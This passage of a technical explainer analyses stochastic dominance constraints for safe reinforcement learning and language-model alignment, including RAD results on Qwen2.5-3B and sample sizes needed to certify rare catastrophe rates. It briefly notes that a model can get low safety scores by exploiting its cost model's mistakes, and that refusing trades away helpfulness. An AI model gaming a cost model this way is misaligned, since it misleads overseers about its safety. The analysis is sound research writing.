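We can instead replace the constraint with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above 10. The learned policy then has the lower expected total when $\lambda$ is small, and the cautious policy does when $\lambda$ is large. They tie at $\lambda = 0.57/0.18$, or about 3.17. At that value, a catastrophe counts as $100 + 3.17 \times 90$, or about 385, which makes it 38.5 times as bad as an ordinary failure, compared with ten times on the original scale.

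With charges $\lambda_\eta \ge 0$ at several levels, the total charge for a cost $c$ is

$$v(c) = \sum_\eta \lambda_\eta\,(c-\eta)_+ ,$$

which never falls as $c$ rises and is convex, like the $v$ of a risk-averse decision-maker in the previous section. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved the corresponding result for profits, where the multipliers are concave, non-decreasing utility functions. For first-order constraints the utility function still never decreases, but it need not be concave. In the version based on Lorenz curves, it is rank-dependent, so the weight on an outcome depends on its position in the distribution.

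The figure of 385 depends on which policies are available, so it can't replace an argument about how bad a catastrophe is, even though nobody had to choose it. If the cautious policy had ordinary failures in only 4% of runs, the company would use it all the time, the constraint would have no effect, and the multiplier would be zero. The multiplier measures how much tightening the constraint worsens the best achievable mean. Reducing the permitted excess by 0.01 would raise that mean by about 0.03.

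The company also cannot drop the constraint and just give the price to an ordinary learning algorithm. At $\lambda = 3.17$, the learned policy alone scores the same as the mixture, so the algorithm could return the learned policy, which violates the constraint.

### Policies that act over many steps

The mixture was easy to optimise because every expected value was linear in $w$. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) uses the same linearity for policies that make a sequence of decisions. In a Markov decision process, the policy chooses an action $a$ in state $s$, and the next state is $j$ with probability $P(j \mid s,a)$. Each step gives a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$.

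Instead of optimising the policy directly, Haskell and Jain optimise its occupancy measure $x(s,a)$, the long-run fraction of steps on which the system is in state $s$ and the policy takes action $a$. With finitely many states and actions, and a benchmark $Y$ with finitely many possible values, the problem for costs is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(j,a) = \sum_{s,a} P(j \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } j,\\
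& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,\\
& \sum_{s,a} (c(s,a)-\eta)_+\,x(s,a) \le E[(Y-\eta)_+] \quad \text{for every value } \eta \text{ of } Y.
\end{aligned}
$$

The condition for each state $j$ requires the system to enter $j$ as often as it is there, so that $x$ describes something a policy could produce. The last line is the dominance constraint. Its excesses are fixed numbers that can be calculated in advance, so it needs no extra variables. A first-order constraint would also be linear here, because the fraction of steps above a cost level is a sum of values of $x$. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x$ over all actions in $s$.

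Haskell and Jain show that, under some technical conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. It may have to choose actions at random, as the company's mixture did. The method requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown, and the paper leaves learning them to future work.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme whose variables are the prices of the first one's constraints. Here the dual leads to an equation for the best action in each state that the policy visits:

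$$g + h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - v(c(s,a)) + \sum_j P(j \mid s,a)\,h(j) \Big\}.$$

Here $h(s)$ measures how good it is to be in state $s$, and $g$ is the average reward per step after the charge. Without $v$, the equation is the standard one from dynamic programming. The dominance constraint adds the charge $v(c)$ to each action, and at the optimum the average charge is the same for the policy and the benchmark.

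The linear form has a further advantage when the benchmark is a policy that the learner can reproduce, because Haskell and Jain's duality result for finite problems does not depend on the Slater condition. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's general theory does rely on this condition, which requires some decision to satisfy the constraint with slack. A trusted baseline satisfies its own constraint only with equality, and sometimes no other policy satisfies it.

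### Cost per step or cost per episode

The constraint in this programme compares the distribution of single-step costs rather than the total cost of an episode, which can make a large difference for safety.

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step where it breaks a speed limit, and each episode lasts 100 steps. The baseline breaks the limit on ten steps in every episode. A new policy breaks it on all 100 steps of one episode in ten and never in the others. Under both policies, 10% of steps cost 1, so the new policy passes. But the new policy's total cost is 100 in one episode in ten, while the baseline's is always 10. Tetteh and Fleming found the same pattern in limits on average cost.

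Haskell and Jain also give a version that discounts later steps, weighting step $t$ by $\delta^t$ for some $\delta$ below 1. They say they are interested in the distribution of the discounted total, but their constraint measures the shortfall at each step before adding up the steps, so it is still a constraint on steps. The weights also add up to $1/(1-\delta)$ instead of 1, so anyone using this version has to scale the benchmark to match. With $\delta = 0.99$ and no scaling, a policy that exactly reproduced the benchmark at every step would be measured as having 100 times the benchmark's expected shortfall.

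A designer can constrain the episode total by adding the cost so far to the state and counting all of it at the last step. The programme then needs a separate copy of each state for every possible running total. Haskell and Jain mention an earlier paper by Borkar and Jain that did limit the CVaR of the total cost over a fixed number of steps. Borkar and Jain argued that this kind of linear formulation does not apply to the problem and used an iterative algorithm instead.

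Even without running totals, many systems have too many states to list. Haskell and Jain suggest approximating $h$ and $v$ by weighted sums of a few chosen functions, then imposing the dual's conditions only on a random sample of states and actions. They cite a theorem on the required sample size. With 100 weights to fit, about 286,000 sampled pairs are enough to be 99% confident that at most 1% of the conditions fail. That 1% is measured under the distribution used to sample the pairs, so the failures may include conditions at the rarely visited states where catastrophes begin. Using only a few functions for $v$ also weakens the dominance constraint, which then protects only the decision-makers whose preferences those functions can represent.

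### Training large policies with samples

A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and its costs are not linear in them. Developers train such networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly in a direction that improves an objective on a batch of samples. Dai and colleagues' method, light-SD, adapts the Lagrangian approach to gradient descent.

For a second-order constraint on costs, each update starts with a batch of costs from the new policy and one from the benchmark. The algorithm calculates each batch's average excess above many levels and finds the level where the new policy is worst relative to the benchmark. It then adjusts the parameters to improve the objective and reduce the policy's excess above that level. If the batches show no violation, the update only improves the objective. Finding the worst level takes little more computation than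 sorting the two batches, so 100,000 samples of each are manageable. A first-order constraint depends on whether each run exceeds a level, which is a step function with no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Dai and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve.

Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges and report that it needs much less memory and computation on problems from finance and supply-chain management. But it solves a relaxed problem. The exact method allows the penalty for a violation to be as large as necessary, which makes the search over utility functions unmanageable, so they restrict the penalties to sum to one.

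In the company's example, this restriction would change which policy is chosen. The constraint holds only if the charge is at least 3.17. With a charge of 1, the learned policy has a penalised cost of 0.57 (0.48 plus 0.09 for its violation), and the half-and-half mixture has 0.765. The optimisation would therefore choose the learned policy, which violates the constraint. Dividing the objective by ten has the same effect as raising the limit on the charge to ten, and the optimisation would then choose the mixture. But an engineer does not know the necessary charge in advance, so the trained policy still needs a separate test for dominance.

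Sometimes the baseline exists only as a record of behaviour, such as that of careful human drivers. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) train a policy from demonstrations and use the demonstrations' reward distribution as the benchmark. They don't know what the demonstrators valued, so they aim for dominance across a range of possible reward functions.

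### When the benchmark is the current policy

A fixed benchmark doesn't determine which of several acceptable policies is best. In *Beyond Expectations* (2024; later version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Cen, Mei and colleagues argue that two policies can both dominate the benchmark and have the same mean, even though one dominates the other. Their method compares each new policy with the current one. Chittepu and colleagues, by contrast, keep a fixed reference in their method for language models.

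For costs and second-order dominance, Cen and colleagues' measure of how a policy with parameters $\theta$ compares with the incumbent $\theta'$ is

$$\Omega(\theta, \theta') = \max_{\eta \in [a,b]} \Big( E[(C_\theta - \eta)_+] - E[(C_{\theta'} - \eta)_+] \Big).$$

If $\Omega$ is $-0.01$, the new policy's expected excess is lower by at least 0.01 at every level in the interval. Training lowers $\Omega$ by gradient descent. Once the sample estimate of $\Omega$ is at or below $-\epsilon/2$, for a chosen margin $\epsilon$, the new policy becomes the incumbent and the process repeats. Training stops if a set number of updates brings no such improvement.

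This procedure can protect a trusted baseline if training starts from it. $\Omega$ satisfies a triangle inequality: the value for the latest policy against the first is at most the sum of the values for all the steps between. Every accepted step has a negative value, so, apart from sampling error, each new incumbent is better than the original baseline at every level in the interval. To save computation, Cen and colleagues suggest using samples from earlier rounds instead of fresh samples from the incumbent. This weakens the protection because the new policy is then compared with a mixture of past policies.

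As in the bounded-interval relaxation described earlier, the interval has to leave out the most extreme costs, because no policy can reduce the expected excess by a fixed margin near the baseline's maximum. With the company's baseline and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the interval might end at 90, where the expected excess is 0.01. Suppose a new policy replaced all the catastrophes with a single kind of disaster, costing 1,000 once in a million runs. Its expected excess at 90 would be 0.0009, so it would pass there, although exact dominance would rule it out.

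When training stops, with high probability no other policy that the parameters allow could improve on the final one by more than $\epsilon$ at every level in the interval. This optimality guarantee is weak. In the company's example, neither the baseline nor the learned policy dominates the other, so if they were the only options, training that started from either would stop at once. The guarantee therefore doesn't tell a developer who starts from an untrusted policy how the result compares with a trusted one.

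The theorem also assumes that the outcome in each scenario is a concave function of the parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because changing the policy changes which situations arise. Cen and colleagues give a version of the algorithm for reinforcement learning, but their proof does not cover it.

They tested the method on a small grid world in which an agent gains 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for falling off a cliff. Random slips make the shortest route dangerous, but the game was tuned so that this route and a safer detour had similar average returns. Their method and a standard policy-gradient method ended with nearly equal average returns of 0.484 and 0.479, but the standard method's policy was more likely to fall. This is evidence that their method can find the safer of two policies with similar average returns.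 However, the environment was very simple, and the experiment did not measure whether the final policy dominated a trusted baseline.

A single cost number may hide important differences, for example if a driving policy causes fewer injuries but more property damage. Full second-order dominance is harder to enforce with several kinds of outcome because, as Haskell and Jain explain, no simple family of hinges can represent every risk-averse preference. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower comparison. In its simplest form, the comparison is between the policies' probabilities that every objective falls at or below its own threshold at the same time, for each combination of thresholds. For costs, the company would compare how often injuries and property damage are both high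 in the same run, without having to decide how much damage is as bad as an injury.

Kaya and colleagues also use the incumbent as the benchmark and train against the combination of thresholds where the new policy compares worst. They smooth the hinges to make the gradients more stable. Under some regularity assumptions, their algorithm reaches a point where no available policy can improve on the incumbent by more than $\epsilon$. As with Cen and colleagues' method, a company that wants a bound relative to its trusted baseline must either start training from that baseline or compare the final policy with it separately.

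## What happened when AI models were trained this way?

Cen and colleagues' grid world was much simpler than a chatbot. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues applied first-order dominance to a language model using Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Most of RAD's parts come from Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### From Safe RLHF to RAD

Safe RLHF caps the average cost of a language model's replies. A cost model assigns the costs and a reward model scores helpfulness, and both learn from people's comparisons between pairs of replies. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that capping the average is a compromise, because keeping the cost of every possible reply below zero is hard to achieve with a neural network.

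The costs come from a formula that turns comparisons into scores. If $c(A)$ and $c(B)$ are the costs of two replies, the predicted probability that a person finds $A$ more harmful is

$$P(A \text{ worse than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(A)-c(B))}}.$$

If 99% of people agree that $A$ is worse, the formula puts the two costs about 4.6 apart. The gap is the same whether $A$ is an insult or a working recipe for a bomb, because it depends on the share of people who agree, not on how much damage a reply would do. This matters more for RAD's training, which adds up differences in cost, than for an exact first-order test, which uses only the ranking of outcomes.

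Later methods changed the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one of them, HC-RLHF, keeps the limit on average cost but requires the model to meet it with high confidence. RAD compares the whole cost distribution with that of the supervised model, which serves as the baseline. With $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy and $q_u(C)$ for the quantile of a cost $C$, the problem is

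$$\max_\pi\ E[r] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int_0^1 \big(q_u(C_0) - q_u(C_\pi)\big)_+ \, du \ \ge\ \kappa .$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the KL term measures how far the learned policy's reply probabilities have moved from the baseline's. The integral adds up the gaps at every quantile where the learned policy has the lower cost, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement the developer requires.

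### How the training works

The true quantiles are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them. It samples replies from both policies, scores them with the cost model and sorts the scores. It can then pair the costs by rank and add up the differences where the learned policy has the lower cost. In the earlier four-scenario example, the baseline's costs were 0, 0, 10 and 40 and candidate A's were 0, 0, 0 and 45. Candidate A has the lower cost only in the third pair, by 10, so the average favourable gap over the four pairs is 2.5.

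Pairing by rank gives the smallest total. If we paired candidate A's 45 with the baseline's 10, one of A's zeros would be paired with the baseline's 40, and the average would rise to 10. Finding the pairing between two sets with the smallest total is an optimal transport problem. Chittepu and colleagues use this form because it has a smooth approximation. An exact pairing can change abruptly when two values swap ranks, which makes gradients unreliable, so they split each value among several partners. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the split by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until each has the right total.

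The training signal for a reply is its reward plus a bonus for low cost. Before smoothing, the bonus counts the quantiles where the learned policy is ahead of the baseline and the reply's cost is no higher than the quantile's. A multiplier on the bonus rises while the total gap is below $\kappa$ and falls once the gap is above it. The exact gradient would also divide each quantile's contribution by the density of costs there. The algorithm skips this division because the density is unknown, which weakens the signal from the tail, where costs are sparse.

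A developer can also multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight $w(u)$, using the same weightings as spectral risk measures. Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of RAD, including one with equal weights, one with the weight concentrated around a single quantile, and a CVaR version with a weight of 10 on the worst tenth of outcomes.

### What the constraint leaves out

RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the total of the favourable gaps but does not limit the adverse gaps, where the learned policy has the higher cost. Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD as enforcing first-order dominance, but they acknowledge that a large favourable total does not by itself establish dominance.

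In the running example, the two totals are the areas calculated earlier for almost stochastic dominance, 0.70 in the learned policy's favour and 0.09 against it. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the learned policy meets the constraint even though it has twice as many catastrophes as the baseline.

The learned policy could cause far more catastrophes and still meet the constraint. If every run that went wrong under it ended in catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would be 3% instead of 0.2%. The favourable total would still be 0.70, because it comes entirely from runs that now go well. The policy would therefore meet the constraint with 30 times the baseline's catastrophes and a mean cost of 3, nearly three times the baseline's. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth wouldn't help, because that multiplies both totals by ten and raises the favourable total to 7.

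The favourable total minus the adverse total equals the reduction in mean cost, which is $0.70 - 0.09 = 0.61$ for the original learned policy. So a policy that lowers the mean by at least $\kappa$ has a favourable total of at least $\kappa$, but a policy can reach that total without lowering the mean by that much. With equal weights, this makes RAD's constraint weaker than a Safe RLHF limit set $\kappa$ below the baseline's mean. The other versions are weaker in the same way. For example, any policy that lowers CVaR by $\kappa$ meets the CVaR-weighted constraint, but so do some policies that raise CVaR.

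For a weighting $w$, Chittepu and colleagues prove that

$$\rho_w(C_\pi) \le \rho_w(C_0) - \kappa + A_w,$$

where $\rho_w$ is the corresponding risk measure and $A_w$ is the weighted adverse total. The guarantee of an improvement of $\kappa$ holds only if $A_w$ is zero. They reply that, in practice, the adverse total falls during training and typically approaches zero.

That is plausible, because the bonus never increases with a reply's cost, so training generally favours lower-cost replies. But the bonus may not distinguish between bad replies and terrible ones. In the running example, the learned policy is ahead only at quantiles where its cost is 0, so a reply with a cost of 0 earns the bonus, while replies with costs of 10 and 100 both earn nothing. Training would reduce failures overall, but it wouldn't directly push the policy to remove the catastrophic ones first.

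Chittepu and colleagues report the favourable total minus the adverse total, but they don't report the adverse total on its own, either during training or at the end. The difference is positive for all seven versions against the supervised model. It would also be positive for the learned policy in the running example, so it doesn't show whether the adverse gaps disappeared.

Limiting the adverse total itself would be more direct. Exact first-order dominance requires that total to be zero. A limit of 0.05 would rule out the learned policy in the example, but it would still allow about 560 extra catastrophes per million runs if each replaced an ordinary failure.

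### Results for the language model

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. Chittepu and colleagues first trained it to follow instructions, which gave them the supervised baseline. They then trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about which replies are more helpful and which are more harmful. They set $\kappa = 10$ for RAD and, because the supervised model's average cost was about zero, gave Safe RLHF a matching threshold of $-10$. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

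They ran two tests of harm. In the first, the cost model classified replies to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. The second used HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies and not used in training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared pairs of replies and picked the less harmful one or marked a tie. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds. All HarmBench comparisons are against Safe RLHF.

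| Model | Replies judged safe | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
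| RAD, single quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | | |
| Supervised model | 55% ± 0 | 11.5% ± 2.5 | 68.1% ± 2.6 |

Both RAD and Safe RLHF were much safer than the supervised model. The difference between the two methods is smaller and less certain. Five of the seven RAD versions had a higher share of safe replies than Safe RLHF, but the equal-weights and single-quantile versions had a lower share.

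The CVaR version's 97%, compared with 93%, was measured with the same cost model used to train the models. A language model can learn to get low scores by exploiting the cost model's mistakes, and this test would count the result as safe. The Safe RLHF model was also trained against that cost model, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

On HarmBench, an independent check, the CVaR version led by only 3.7 percentage points, with a spread of about seven points on each figure. The power version had the strongest result, winning about ten points more often than it lost, with a spread of less than three points on either figure. With equal weights, RAD lost slightly more often than it won.

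Neither test measures how bad the worst replies are. The first counts a mild insult and a bomb recipe as one unsafe reply each, and the second counts a slightly worse reply and a catastrophic one as one loss each. A model could therefore do better on both tests while its rare catastrophic replies became more common.

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the CVaR version had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF over the worst tenth of replies, as scored by the cost model. The difference was more than five times the spread across seeds. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost, as one would expect when all the weight is on the tail. This result suggests that the weighting works as intended for the worst 10% of replies, but it doesn't show whether the worst 0.1% improved.

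The extra safety seems to have made some versions less helpful. By the reward model's scores, the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions gave the more helpful reply less often than Safe RLHF did. The other four, including the power version, were about as helpful. RAD needed two graphics processors instead of four because it does not train an extra network to predict future costs.

### Other ways to use dominance in training

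An earlier method, AOT, comes from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024). It uses replies that people chose and replies that they rejected. For each reply, it calculates how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does. To make the values for chosen replies dominate those for rejected ones, AOT sorts both sets, pairs them by rank and penalizes any pair in which the chosen reply's value is lower than the rejected reply's or too close to it.

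Melnyk and colleagues tested AOT on models with about seven billion parameters. One version raised a model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 17.1% to 31.3%, while the best competing method reached 27.7%. Larger batches gave better results, as their theory predicted. But AOT's dominance condition compares preferred replies with rejected ones, not the harm from the new model with the harm from a trusted one. The researchers caution that AOT is not enough to make a model safe to deploy.

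In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the baseline is the initial policy, and the new policy must dominate it according to every user's ranking of outcomes. The method, SDPO, moves probability from one outcome to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first. This protects a minority whose losses would not show up in an average.

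The experiment had two simulated users and a robot moving across a plane. Both users preferred short routes, but only one cared about avoiding certain regions. To test dominance, Farajzadeh and colleagues took 100 routes each from the old and new policies and counted how many new routes they could pair with a different old route that the user liked less. SDPO achieved 100% for one user and 98.8% for the other. A competing method achieved 100% and 41%, although its average reward improved more. SDPO gave up some of the possible average gain to improve both users' results. However, the test problem is very small, and the percentages don't show whether the unpaired 1.2% were the worst routes, which would matter to a user concerned about rare bad outcomes.

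In a third approach, *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the designer specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs, including the share of episodes that may exceed the budget. During training, the algorithm measures how far recent costs depart from this distribution and uses the result to calculate an upper bound on risk. While the bound is low enough, training improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm ignores the reward and reduces cost.

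To keep the calculation stable, SteinGate treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget. If the company in the running example set a budget of 10, ordinary failures and catastrophes would look the same. If it also used the baseline's distribution as the reference, the learned policy would incur no penalty for its extra catastrophes, because it would reach the budget in 3% of runs, compared with 10% for the baseline. A budget of 100 would separate the two kinds of failure, so the choice of budget determines which catastrophes the method can detect.

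Training can also be made sensitive to the tail without a dominance constraint. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a risk measure such as CVaR each time the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word). The token's value then depends more on the bad ways the reply could continue. They train first for helpfulness and then for safety.

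Models trained this way were reportedly more helpful and less harmful overall than Safe RLHF models, with less variation in their harmlessness scores. But the safety test had only 83 prompts, and another language model judged the replies. If a model produced a catastrophic reply to one prompt in a thousand, a test of that size would have about an 8% chance of including one. The narrower spread of scores is therefore weak evidence that the method suppresses rare, severe harms.

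### When can training reduce the tail without ruining performance?

A training method can find a policy that performs well and has a small tail of bad outcomes only if such a policy exists and the learner can reach it. Tetteh and Fleming, whose October 2026 tests of standard algorithms appeared earlier, also studied when these conditions hold. They again limited the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes to 25.

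They first tried to fix the navigation task on which the standard algorithms had failed. They tested four kinds of stricter constraint:

- a learned prediction of which states are still safe, with reward pursued only in those states
- a running record of how much of the cost budget remains
- a penalty that depends on the ten most recent episodes, using their worst cost or their spread
- a model of the whole distribution of future costs in each state

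None of the penalties made the robot safe. As they increased, the robot almost stopped doing its task and its return fell towards zero, but the mean cost of its worst episodes stayed above about 130.

Tetteh and Fleming trained a method called OQ-SAC, which penalizes high predicted costs in the tail and explores actions that might be both rewarding and safe. On three of four speed-limited running tasks, it met the limit on every seed, and on the fourth it met the limit on four of five seeds. On the HalfCheetah running task, the worst tenth of its episodes had zero cost, and its average return was 2,868. A standard method with a penalty on average cost had a return of 3,146, but its worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 581. OQ-SAC's return was therefore about 9% lower. On four navigation tasks, however, OQ-SAC never met the limit.

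The focus on the tail was not essential to this success. On two of the running tasks, OQ-SAC also met the limit on every seed when it penalized average cost instead, and when it kept the tail penalty but dropped the special exploration. Giving standard methods a lower cost budget also worked in some single-seed tests.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. In 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC was safe every time, with a median return of 2,931. On one navigation task, its safe episodes had almost no return. On another, only 7% of episodes were both safe and successful, which is too few for the policy to control its worst tenth of episodes.

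This explanation fits all eight tasks, but every success was in running and every complete failure was in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Another test varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the mean cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the cost rose to 397. However, the result for two hazards didn't fit this pattern, the test used only one seed, and the policy exceeded the limit even with one hazard.

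Chemingui and colleagues had more success with SteinGate on the navigation task where the four stricter constraints had failed. Near the end of training, SteinGate stayed within a budget of 25 in 98.7% of episodes, with an average return of 9.8 in those episodes. They trained for ten times as many steps as Tetteh and Fleming, so some of the earlier failures may be due to the methods or the amount of training. But 9.8 is well below the return of about 25 that less safe policies achieved. The 98.7% figure also doesn't show how far the other 1.3% of episodes went over budget, so it is unclear whether SteinGate met the limit on the worst tenth.

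Unlike a navigating robot, a chatbot can nearly always refuse, which is usually safe but often unhelpful. If a prompt has an answer that is both safe and helpful, training may reduce the tail with little loss of helpfulness. Otherwise, refusing may be the only way to do so. The results for the CVaR version of RAD are consistent with this, since it had the highest share of safe replies but was less helpful than Safe RLHF. The power version, however, had nearly as high a share of safe replies without a similar loss of helpfulness.

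## How many scenarios does the estimate need?

Every method so far needs cost distributions that nobody knows exactly. In practice, a company checks the dominance constraint on a finite set of scenarios, which is called a sampled constraint. How many scenarios it needs depends on what it wants to estimate and whether it fixed the policy before looking at the results.

### A policy fixed in advance

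Suppose the company runs a policy on $n$ independent scenarios and records the share of runs $\hat F_n(x)$ that cost at most $x$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far this share can stray from the true probability $F(x)$, at all cost levels at once:

$$P\Big(\sup_x |\hat F_n(x) - F(x)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.36/\sqrt{n}$. With 95% confidence, the whole true curve lies within that distance of the recorded one. The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as the scenarios come from the same source as the runs in deployment. It bounds the whole distribution rather than only its mean, as first-order dominance requires.

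The band is very wide compared with the probabilities of rare events. With 10,000 scenarios it extends 0.0136 on each side, more than 13 times the baseline's catastrophe rate of 0.001. Narrowing it to 0.001 on each side takes about 1.84 million scenarios. Second-order dominance has the same problem. The expected excess above 10 is the area under the exceedance curve from 10 to 100, so the error can be as large as $90 \times 0.0136$, or 1.22, while the baseline's expected excess is only 0.09. This bound assumes that no cost can exceed 100.

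The band is this wide because it has the same width everywhere and must cover the middle of the distribution, where estimates are noisiest. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated probability is 0.005 if the true value is 0.5, but only 0.0003 if the true value is 0.001. A company that cares about one cost level can therefore do much better with a test aimed at that level.

The simplest such test runs the policy $n$ times and counts catastrophes. A policy with catastrophe rate $p$ completes all $n$ runs without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so if no catastrophe occurs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most $3/n$. Showing that the rate is at most 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. If one catastrophe occurs, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 runs in total.

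Safe policies often fail this test. A policy exactly as safe as the baseline has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs, and a policy ten times safer still fails the test about a quarter of the time.

Comparing two policies takes more data, because the company has to estimate both rates. The table gives approximate numbers for the running example, with 95% confidence and, where the result depends on luck, an 80% chance of success.

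| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a rate is at most 0.001, with no catastrophe in the test | 3,000 |
| Detect that one policy's rate is 0.002 and the other's is 0.001 | 18,500 per policy |
| Show that a policy with a rate of 0.0005 is safer than the baseline | 37,000 per policy |
| Estimate all exceedance probabilities to within 0.001 | 1,840,000 |

The figure of 18,500 comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions,

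$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company already knew the baseline's rate from long service, about 9,000 runs of the learned policy would be enough. Running both policies on the same scenarios can also help. In the most favourable case, the learned policy repeats all of the baseline's catastrophes and adds its own, and about 6,700 shared scenarios reveal the difference.

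The 18,500 figure comes from a test that treats the learned policy as no worse than the baseline unless the data show otherwise. A company that collects very little data will therefore approve almost any policy. It could instead approve a policy only when the data show that it is safer than the baseline. Under that rule, a policy exactly as safe as the baseline passes only 5% of the time, however many runs the company makes, and a policy with half the baseline's catastrophe rate needs the 37,000 runs in the table.

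### Why small tails need more data

An estimate of CVaR for the worst fraction $\beta$ uses only about $n\beta$ of the $n$ runs. If $q$ is the quantile where the tail begins, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[(C-q)_+\big]}{n}}.$$

For the baseline, $q$ is 10 whether the company looks at the worst 5% or the worst 1%, so only the factor $1/\beta$ changes. With 10,000 runs, the baseline's CVaR is 11.8 (standard error 0.6) for the worst 5% and 19 (standard error 2.8) for the worst 1%. The learned policy's CVaR for the worst 1% is 28 (standard error 4.0). The difference between the policies is 9 (standard error 4.9), which is weak evidence that the learned policy is worse. Detecting this difference reliably still takes about 18,500 runs per policy, because the whole difference comes from the number of catastrophes.

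*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) studies policies that act over many steps. Its general upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with the square of how steeply the risk formula rises with cost. For CVaR this slope is $1/\beta$, so going from the worst 5% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 25, as in the running example. In systems with finitely many states, the bound for evaluating a given policy also grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight. Particular systems may need fewer samples than the bound.

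### Policies chosen on the scenarios

All of these figures assume that the company picked the policy before seeing the scenarios. If it tries many policies and keeps the one with the best record, some of that record is luck. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates, all with a catastrophe rate of 0.002, and gives each its own test of 3,000 runs. Each candidate has only a 0.25% chance of finishing its test without a catastrophe, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. The company would then claim a rate of at most 0.001 for a policy whose true rate is twice that.

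The standard correction divides the permitted error of 5% among the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a clean record has to cover about 9,900 runs instead of 3,000, and with a million candidates, about 16,800. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But an optimiser searches a continuous range of policies, so the candidates can't be counted.

Sample average approximation is the usual way to optimise with scenarios. It replaces every expectation in the problem with an average over the sample and then solves the problem as if those averages were exact. The linear programmes described earlier do this when their scenarios are samples. Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2009), in *Sample Average Approximation of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Programs*, analysed the method for second-order dominance. For costs, their sampled constraint is

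$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \Big[(C_j(z)-\eta)_+ - (C_{0,j}-\eta)_+\Big] \le \iota \quad \text{for every } \eta \in [a,b],$$

where $C_j(z)$ and $C_{0,j}$ are the costs of decision $z$ and of the benchmark in scenario $j$, and $\iota$ is a small positive tolerance.

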